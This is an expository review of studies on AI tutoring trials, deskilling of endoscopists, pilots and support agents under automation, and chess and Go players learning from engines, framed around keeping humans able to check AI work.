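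*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial that tested an AI tutor without giving students extra lesson time. It enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons, in a mode that mostly asks guiding questions, while the other half had only ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups got the same training, and an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, developed and ran the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,423 students took both tests, and dropout was not linked to group.

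This is better evidence than the Nigerian trial, though Google was testing its own product and the true effect could be close to zero. Some of the gain may come from novelty, since teachers reported that students rushed to class for the Gemini lessons. The LearnLM team equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. Typical progress in low- and middle-income countries is so slow, at roughly 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year by this conversion, that any decent improvement converts to a year or more, so the figure does not mean that students covered more than a year's mathematics in eight weeks.

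The largest effect comes from Harvard, where Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Oreopoulos and Low say the AI lesson roughly doubled students' gains on a test taken straight afterwards. According to the website Live in the Future, the study had 194 students and found an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and students spent 49 minutes on the AI lesson instead of 60. The AI clearly explained that lesson well, but an immediate test on a single lesson measures a lot that students forget by the end of the year, so the effect is not comparable to a gain on a school exam.

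Smaller gaps between AI and people would still matter, because AI is much cheaper. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. In British schools, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of about a third of a standard deviation in science. The researchers call this result provisional because many students dropped out and the questions closely followed the curriculum the tool taught.

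### AI behind a human teacher

In some trials, a qualified person checks the AI's messages before the student sees them. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools for seven weeks. When students got a question wrong on Eedi's mathematics platform, some saw a prewritten hint and others entered a chat. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor or to the LearnLM model, and a tutor checked every message the model drafted.

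After an AI session, students got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point difference between AI and human sessions has an interval of −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the AI sessions may have had no advantage. The same students switched between AI and human sessions, so the trial could not measure the effect of months of AI tutoring.

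The tutors in this trial oversaw the AI and approved about three quarters of its 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later review of the messages they had changed found five factual errors. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from the drafts, for example to ask students why they had chosen a wrong answer. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is a rare sign that supervising AI can make the supervisor better at the work. The tutors also kept teaching students themselves on the same days, which may have helped.

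Tutor CoPilot also assists tutors, by suggesting what to say during a live session. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it over two months with 900 tutors and 1,800 American school students. Students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and students of inexperienced or low-rated tutors gained most. The trial measured the tutors' assisted performance, so it doesn't show whether they would teach any better once the suggestions stopped.

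Sungu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite when they gave 193 Turkish teachers a general chatbot for a semester. Average exam scores did not change, but students became less motivated, and the students of weaker teachers scored lower. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce teaching materials and revised them little. The results may differ because a tutor who gets a suggestion mid-conversation must decide whether it fits the student, while a teacher can hand out a finished worksheet without reading it closely. However, Walker and colleagues note that the studies do not isolate the cause.

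### Nineteen universities

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest positive trial so far. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mainly in applied science and mathematics, over three semesters. The team included Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish chatbot trial. They helped instructors build AI tools that the instructors thought would suit their courses, including coaches that ask questions, practice tutors and simulated business meetings. Most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. Classes in the control group had to wait a term before using their tools.

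Li and colleagues compared how much each class's exam results improved on those from earlier years. Students took the exams without AI, typically on paper under supervision. Classes with AI improved by 0.32 standard deviations more, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The interval is wide for such a large trial because the researchers randomised whole classes, and the analysis of exam scores covered only 44 experimental runs of a class.

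Excitement probably does not explain this result, since neither engagement nor course evaluations improved. But instructors who design new tools for their courses have also spent time thinking about where their students struggle, which the control instructors had not yet done. The courses also used their own exams, so a practice tool could match the exam very closely. The trial shows that instructors can raise exam scores when they redesign part of a course around AI, but not that AI would do the same without the redesign.

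### When students can ignore the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low ran one of the longest trials, over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some year groups spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

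The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or 0.14 for a student who took part for the whole of the second year. That is about what other research predicts for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. Students hardly used the tutor. Nearly all tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students using a different AI tutor averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended two half-hour sessions, according to LA School Report.

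A companion experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues' *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), isolated the effect of the AI by giving nearly 7,000 students the same practice software with or without an AI tutor. Students with the tutor answered more accurately but worked more slowly and got through fewer questions. A week later, they had not learned measurably more overall, though they did better on one practised item if the software had required three correct answers in a row before they moved on. The experiment lasted only one class, so it provides little evidence about long-term use, but it does show that chatting with a tutor takes time away from practice.

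Outside trials, students can choose a chatbot that does the work for them, and many apparently do. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares word problems with graph-based problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on unsupervised word problems. On supervised questions, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a score of 70% to about 64%. Whether AI raises or lowers the ability of a whole generation of students depends on how much they use it as a tutor rather than to do their work.

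### Pooled averages and fading gains

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies into one estimate, often cannot answer that question because some of the studies tested students with the AI still available. In the Turkish trial, for example, averaging the chatbot group's 48% gain in practice with its 17% loss on the exam would give a gain of about 15%, even though the tool left students worse off on their own. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that neither the way researchers measured learning nor the length of the course made a significant difference, but this is reassuring only if its categories separate scores earned with AI from scores earned without it. The OECD's 2026 review of digital education found that gains often disappear and sometimes reverse once students lose access to AI, according to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in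 nearly every classroom*.

Randomised experiments that test students without AI are more useful, but most have been short. Walker and colleagues conclude that no one has yet shown lasting gains. The follow-up tests that found a benefit took place within about a week. Barcaui (2025) gave 85 Brazilian students a surprise test 45 days after they had prepared a presentation, and those who had used ChatGPT did worse. They had also spent less time preparing (3.2 hours rather than 5.8), which may explain their lower scores. In a Turkish economics course with nearly 29,000 students, personalised AI messages raised midterm scores slightly but did not significantly change final exam scores.

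Two trials involving Eedi may soon provide better evidence. Eedi's *Launched* describes a second trial with Google DeepMind, which compares AI tutoring with human tutoring and with ready-made practice material. The trial includes 1,525 students over 12 weeks and measures learning with an independent standardised test. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a planned year-long trial of Eedi with about 5,900 students in 2026–27.

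### From better students to better overseers

Even a modest rise in average ability could greatly increase the number of people able to check difficult work. Suppose checking it requires ability at least two standard deviations above today's average. If ability follows a normal distribution, 2.3% of people qualify now. If everyone gained 0.3 standard deviations, that share would nearly double to 4.5%. A gain of 0.07, as in Tennessee, would raise it to only 2.7%.

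This works only if the strongest students also gain, and the evidence on that is mixed. In both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, students who started out ahead gained more, but leading a class in a school with few resources is different from being near the top of a profession. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes found that AI raised middle scores and left the highest and lowest largely unchanged.

The gains would also have to carry over to finding errors, which none of the large trials measured. Knowing more mathematics should help someone spot a bad proof, but the Turkish students who copied wrong answers could have practised finding errors and mostly did not. The gains would then have to last through years of ordinary AI use at university and at work. A 13-year-old in the Sierra Leone trial is at least ten years away from working as a specialist. If the forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers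 in 2027 are even roughly right, that will be too late to help with the systems they are worried about.

Teaching people who are already close to the job would be faster. The tutors who learned from LearnLM's drafts were experienced teachers who read each draft critically and continued to teach without LearnLM. A hospital or software firm could try something similar by having junior reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's answer. It could then test every few months whether they catch more planted errors without the AI.

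## Doctors, pilots and support agents working without their automation

Four endoscopy centres in Poland have unintentionally shown how experienced doctors perform when their AI is off. In late 2021 they installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Because the centres were in a trial of AI in cancer screening, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. When it was off, doctors had to find every growth themselves, as they had before.

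### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres installed it. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the installation to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

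The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

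The share of adenomas that the doctors caught can't be calculated from the detection rate, because nobody knows how many they missed. If 40% of the patients in each period had an adenoma, the doctors found one in 71% of those patients before and 56% after. If fewer of the later patients had one, the doctors may have been just as good at finding them as before. An employer who plants errors in code doesn't have this problem, because the employer knows how many there are to find.

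In the later months, the rate was 25.3% with AI on and 22.4% without it. The 25.3% is an improvement only over that later rate, because the same doctors had done at least as well on their own in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated what AI adds because doctors in the comparison group had already become worse through using it, which would be a case of baseline drift. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that the idea is hard to support without checking in each trial whether the doctors working without AI had previously been exposed to it.

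### Objections and the authors' reply

The patients differed between the two periods. The later group had more men (45% against 38%), which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. But it was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered the rate. The statistical adjustment used only two age groups, under and over 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains.

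The workload also increased. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies they performed, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, argues that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time (how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out). Such data might have settled the question.

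A comparison group could have dealt with many of these problems. All four centres installed the AI within three weeks of each other, so any other change in Polish endoscopy that winter would have affected them all at about the same time. If two centres had waited a year, the researchers could have checked whether detection fell there too.

Critics also cite the secondary outcomes, but these are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem. Neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. However, adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% was proportionally almost the same as the fall in the main outcome, and it narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but there were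 so few that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

More troubling, a few doctors account for the result. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, and the men's drop is small enough to be due to chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which ordinary months follow unusually good ones. That might explain why those two fell most, but it doesn't explain very well why all four fell, since nobody had chosen them for having high rates that autumn.

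Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the finding but dispute what it means. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is possible, but the study found no improvement elsewhere to make up for the missed adenomas.

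In their reply to this and two other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori made weaker claims than many people who cite them. They described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and said the field now needed trials to find out whether the effect was real. They had already proposed randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order.

If the fall was genuine, it may reflect a change in the doctors' behaviour rather than a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.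 A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less thoroughly when the AI is off. That would be a loss of effort, like the skipped fraction problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Norway and Japan

The best follow-up so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

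The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely, though a smaller loss is quite possible. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. In a model that adjusted for differences between the doctors, almost none of the improvement remained without AI (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34).

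Pedersen and colleagues think the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, which would mean the effect wears off. There are other possible reasons. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, and the adenomas missed in Poland could have been mostly small ones. The inexperienced doctors would normally have improved over the 17 months or so between their first and last phases. A loss from using AI could have cancelled out that improvement, but there is no way to tell without a group that never used AI.

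A Japanese study makes it harder to blame the alternation between days with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Yokohama hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Over the three years, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

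The Japanese result also has problems. The study had a single centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the rooms without AI found larger adenomas more often, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the rooms without AI may also have had sicker patients, despite the researchers' efforts to match the groups. If so, comparing detection rates between the rooms would be unreliable, whichever rooms had the higher rate.

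There is very little evidence outside endoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it and found only the Polish study. In radiology, *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* covers a much longer exposure to AI, about 26 months, but includes only three radiologists, too few to support strong conclusions about the profession.

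Most of the other work in radiology and pathology concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it does not flag. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed something. On those 14, radiologists reading without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) than those reading with it. In pathology, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* notes that most studies have not examined whether pathologists keep an independent judgment when the model is wrong. Automation bias can affect someone on her first day with a tool, so these studies are not evidence of deskilling. For an overseer, automation bias and deskilling could easily add up, because she needs her own skill most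 when the AI has missed something.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so the effects of long use should be easier to see in them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

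Performance on these mental tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying. This suggests that a pilot might keep the skill without flying by hand if she actively follows what the automation does, but that sitting in front of a working system for years isn't enough.

The result fits older research on skill retention. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises this research, which found that without use, people lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. This is bad news for AI oversight, because reviewing code or checking an argument takes almost no physical skill, and noticing that an instrument has failed is very close to noticing that an AI has made a mistake.

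The sixteen pilots were tested only once, after they had started using automation, so the results can't show how much their skills had declined. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map. A larger study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), which Gan and Gan also describe, examined whether practice explains the differences between pilots. Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flight practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience or time since flight school.

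If that relationship is causal, a long career protects a pilot less than hoped, and a veteran who has hardly flown lately may do worse than a younger colleague who flies often. That would also be encouraging, because an airline can schedule more practice but can't give anyone another 20 years of experience. However, pilots who get more practice may differ in other ways, including the aircraft and routes they fly. The study also measured hand-flying, the skill that held up best in the simulator.

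### Practice floors

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Aviation and nuclear power at least have rules that require people to keep doing the job. Such a rule sets a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent practice below which someone may not work unsupervised or at all.

In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in a type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days to serve on that type. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in that role each calendar quarter, which is 56 to 60 hours, or a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an annual operating test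 and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

The pilots' rule requires three landings in 90 days, which show that a pilot has recently landed the aircraft. It does not require her to find her position without a map, diagnose a failed instrument, or do a set share of the flying by hand. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, according to Gan and Gan. The agency also had no process to ensure that pilots trained to monitor automation could still fly without it.

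The reactor rules are a better model for AI oversight because they combine practice with a test and include rare events that an operator may never meet on an ordinary shift. Gan and Gan argue that such rules should protect verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. A software firm could set its minimum practice requirement at the amount reviewers need to keep meeting their target for finding planted security holes without the AI scanner.

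A rule that only counted hours would have missed the problem in Poland, if there was one. The doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without AI, far more than any reasonable minimum would have required. If they were searching less carefully when unaided, more unaided days probably would not help. The hospital could test them on recorded examinations with known adenomas to see whether they still found as many when they knew it was a test. If they did, the hospital would know that the problem was effort and could address that.

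### When the support software went down

Customer-support agents are the best-known example of workers who apparently got better at working without AI because they had used it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a software company. The AI suggested replies based on the conversation, and agents could send, edit or ignore them. On average, agents with the AI resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by roughly 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

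The AI software sometimes failed and stopped giving suggestions, which let the researchers see how the agents did alone. Agents who had been using the AI handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. The improvement was larger for agents who had used the AI longer, and it was clearer among those who had followed its suggestions closely than among those who had mostly ignored them.

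This design is stronger than the Polish one for establishing a cause. The company introduced the AI to different agents at different times, which allowed a comparison between those who had it and those still waiting for it. The comparison removes much of the improvement in speed that comes from experience alone. The agents also could not choose when the software would fail. But outages were rare and usually short, so the estimates are imprecise. An agent who handles an hour without suggestions might still lose what she had learned if the tool disappeared for a year. The agents who followed the suggestions most closely may also have been the ones most willing to learn.

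The outage result measures how fast agents finished a chat. Customers ask many of the same questions, so an agent who has read a good answer 50 times can probably reproduce it, but the study doesn't test whether she would notice if the AI suggested a wrong one. Quality fell slightly among the best agents, possibly because some of them accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves.

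### Why the results differ

| Group | Skill before automation | Time with automation | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists (Budzyń and colleagues) | Very high | About 3 months, on some days | Detection fell, cause disputed |
| Norwegian endoscopists (Pedersen and colleagues) | Mixed | Usually about 100 examinations or more per doctor | No clear change |
| Japanese endoscopists (Okumura and colleagues) | Mixed, no novices | Up to 3 years, in half of the rooms | No decline |
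| Airline pilots (Casner and colleagues) | High | Often many years | Control mostly intact, thinking weaker |
| Support agents (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Mixed, many beginners | Months | Faster than before the AI |

Prior skill probably explains part of the difference, because beginners have more to learn from a good tool and less skill to lose than experts do. The Norwegian beginners don't fit this explanation neatly, because they found more polyps with AI but kept no clear benefit afterwards.

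Experts may also protect themselves by ignoring the tool. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used polyp-detecting AI. Early-career doctors tended to rely on it more and often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the false alarms distracting and stopped using it. In Poland the system came on automatically, so experienced doctors worked with it even if they might have preferred it off. That might be why a group with nearly 28 years' experience showed a fall while the experienced Norwegians, who had to turn their system on themselves, did not. This explanation is tentative, because it draws on only 13 interviews and the Norwegian doctors had agreed to use the AI during the middle phase.

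What the tool displays may matter more than how good it is. The support software showed agents a complete answer, often with an explanation they could use again. A polyp detector draws a box around something. The box shows the doctor where to look this time but not how to search the rest of the bowel, and it leaves her little to remember once it disappears. Many AI code reviewers fall between the two, since they flag a line and explain what is wrong with it. A human reviewer might learn to find the next such error alone by reading the explanation, but probably won't by just accepting the fix.

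These jobs also differ in how quickly people learn of their mistakes. A support agent usually finds out within minutes whether her answer worked, and a pilot flying by hand can see at once that she is drifting off course. An endoscopist rarely learns that she missed an adenoma, and if it turns into cancer, the diagnosis may come years later at another hospital. Slow feedback makes it easy to get worse without noticing. People who review AI output mostly have the same problem. For example, a security hole they miss may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

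These comparisons cannot separate the causes, because the groups differ in every respect. The effect of length of exposure is especially hard to judge, because the pilots had used automation for years but had no test from before it, while the Polish doctors had an earlier measurement but had used AI for only three months. Hospitals that have not yet installed AI can still test their doctors now and test the same people without AI several years later. Software firms may find this harder, since many of their programmers already use AI every day.

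## Chess and Go players after machines overtook them

Chess and Go players have recorded the moves of important games for generations, so researchers can compare how well people played before and after they had strong machines to learn from. Many software firms will never have comparable early measurements. The best chess programs overtook the best human players in the early 2000s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals in both games now have no realistic chance of beating the best machines.

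Researchers measure skill by using a strong program, called an engine, to evaluate each move. The engine estimates the player's position after her move and after the move it rates best, and the difference shows how much worse her move was. Unlike Elo ratings, evaluations by a fixed engine can detect an improvement that all players share.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) applied this method to more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. They also more often played novel moves, which nobody had played in the earlier games, and these moves now tended to go with better play. However, a player may have found a novel move with an engine at home rather than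 inventing it herself.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises two related studies on the size and cause of Go players' improvement. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by just over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained much more than older ones. In the other study, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such an engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it more likely that the engine caused the gain, although the soldiers probably also had less time to practise.

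An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), uses the term "Human-AI Gap" for the difference in quality between human and AI decisions, and treats a shrinking gap as a sign that people are learning. But the gap depends on which engine the researchers chose for comparison. If newer engines improve faster than people do, players can get closer to that engine while falling further behind the best one.

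### Practising against chess computers

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but hardly reached the Soviet Union before 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this delay to estimate how much the machines helped people improve. Its data cover over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Western and Soviet players developed similarly before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, but the difference disappeared after 1989.

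Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points, enough to lift a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. This small gain is an average over everyone in the region, including people who never owned a chess computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more. A second measure, based on the quality of moves, also showed a gain but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

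Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time benefited. The benefit was larger in countries with fewer chess events per player, where people had fewer chances to practise against each other. Both patterns fit the idea that computers were replacing scarce human opponents.

Training with computers also had a drawback. When an opponent made a serious mistake, players with access to chess computers were less likely to turn it into a win than players without access. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that computers don't make the careless mistakes a tired person makes, so people who trained with them had less practice at exploiting such mistakes. This explanation is uncertain because the data show who won but not who noticed the mistake.

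This may still be the study's most important result for oversight. A reviewer whose AI is nearly always right sees few errors, so she could get worse at spotting them even while learning a lot from it about good code. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that an AI might train people better if it occasionally blundered, which is much like planting errors for reviewers to find.

### Better human play and a wider gap

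Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games involving the 20 highest-rated chess players of each year from 1985 to 2021, the 20 best players under 20 and the 20 best over 65. The top players' accuracy began to rise in the mid to late 1990s, as strong programs reached home computers and the internet spread. It levelled off in the early 2010s and dipped at the end of the decade. The juniors improved abruptly around 1999. Young players also reached the top faster. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at 15 years and 6 months, and his record lasted until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months.

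Engines explain only part of the improvement in top chess players' accuracy, because the same years also brought online opponents and huge databases of games. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, but any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s, which were very useful to Go players, did not visibly improve play at the top of chess, possibly because chess players had already been learning from superhuman engines for more than a decade, while Go players had never had one.

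Engines improved much faster than people. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best engine available to players was rated 2712 in 2002 and 2872 in 2006. Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player in their data, did not reach 2872 until 2013. Stockfish 16, released in 2023, is rated above 3550, and later versions are probably stronger. In December 2026, Carlsen still leads the human list with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind him.

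If we take these figures at face value, the engine is about 750 rating points ahead, so Carlsen could expect to score a little over 1% in a match. From 2006 to 2023, the best engine gained about 40 points a year. At that pace, engines took about three months to gain the 11 points that Western players got from access to chess computers.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Human ratings come from games between people, while engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, and only regular games between people and engines could put them on the same scale. The engine ratings for 2006 and 2023 also come from different sources. Converting such large rating gaps into winning chances is unreliable too. Bilalić and colleagues give Stockfish a 99.9% chance of beating a player rated 700 points below it, whereas the Elo formula gives it about 98% of the points. Carlsen's falling rating doesn't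 show that he is playing worse in absolute terms, because his rating also falls if his rivals improve.

Even without exact ratings, it is clear that chess engines pulled ahead of the best human players. In 1997, beating the world champion Garry Kasparov took Deep Blue, a computer that IBM built specially for chess. By the early 2000s, top players said they could no longer keep up with the best programs on an ordinary PC. The best players made better moves in 2010 than in 1995, but over those years they went from being ahead of every engine they could buy to being well behind.

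### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

People usually learn from an engine by having it analyse particular positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract more general ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that a second AI could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Each of these "concepts" came with example positions but no description in words.

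Four grandmasters then took a test in three stages. In the first, each looked for the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuation. In the third, they were given new positions based on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

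Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before the lesson (25%) and 24 of 51 afterwards (47%). All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

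It is less clear what the grandmasters learned, because the study had no control group that took the final test without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have taught the players to look for strange moves. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right for a study of four people. Still, it shows that the best human players may be able to learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge, at least when researchers select the most teachable parts.

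### Telling a strong move from a subtly bad one

An overseer usually has to judge a move the AI has already proposed, which should be easier than finding it. The 25% score before the lesson may therefore understate how many of AlphaZero's good moves grandmasters would recognise. The positions were also unusually hard, because Schut and colleagues looked for ones where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

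But the grandmasters' comments suggest that judging the moves was difficult too. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. One rejected a pawn advance because Black could answer with a rook move that seemed to protect an extra pawn or piece. The rook would be badly placed there, which AlphaZero's evaluation had taken into account. In oversight terms, the grandmaster raised a false alarm, though for a sensible reason.

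Another position shows how similar a good plan and a losing one can look. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn one square, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. Later in this line, White gives up the queen for two weaker pieces. White is then better if Black's pawn has advanced, but lost if it hasn't. A reviewer could understand the idea of the sacrifice and still approve the version that loses.

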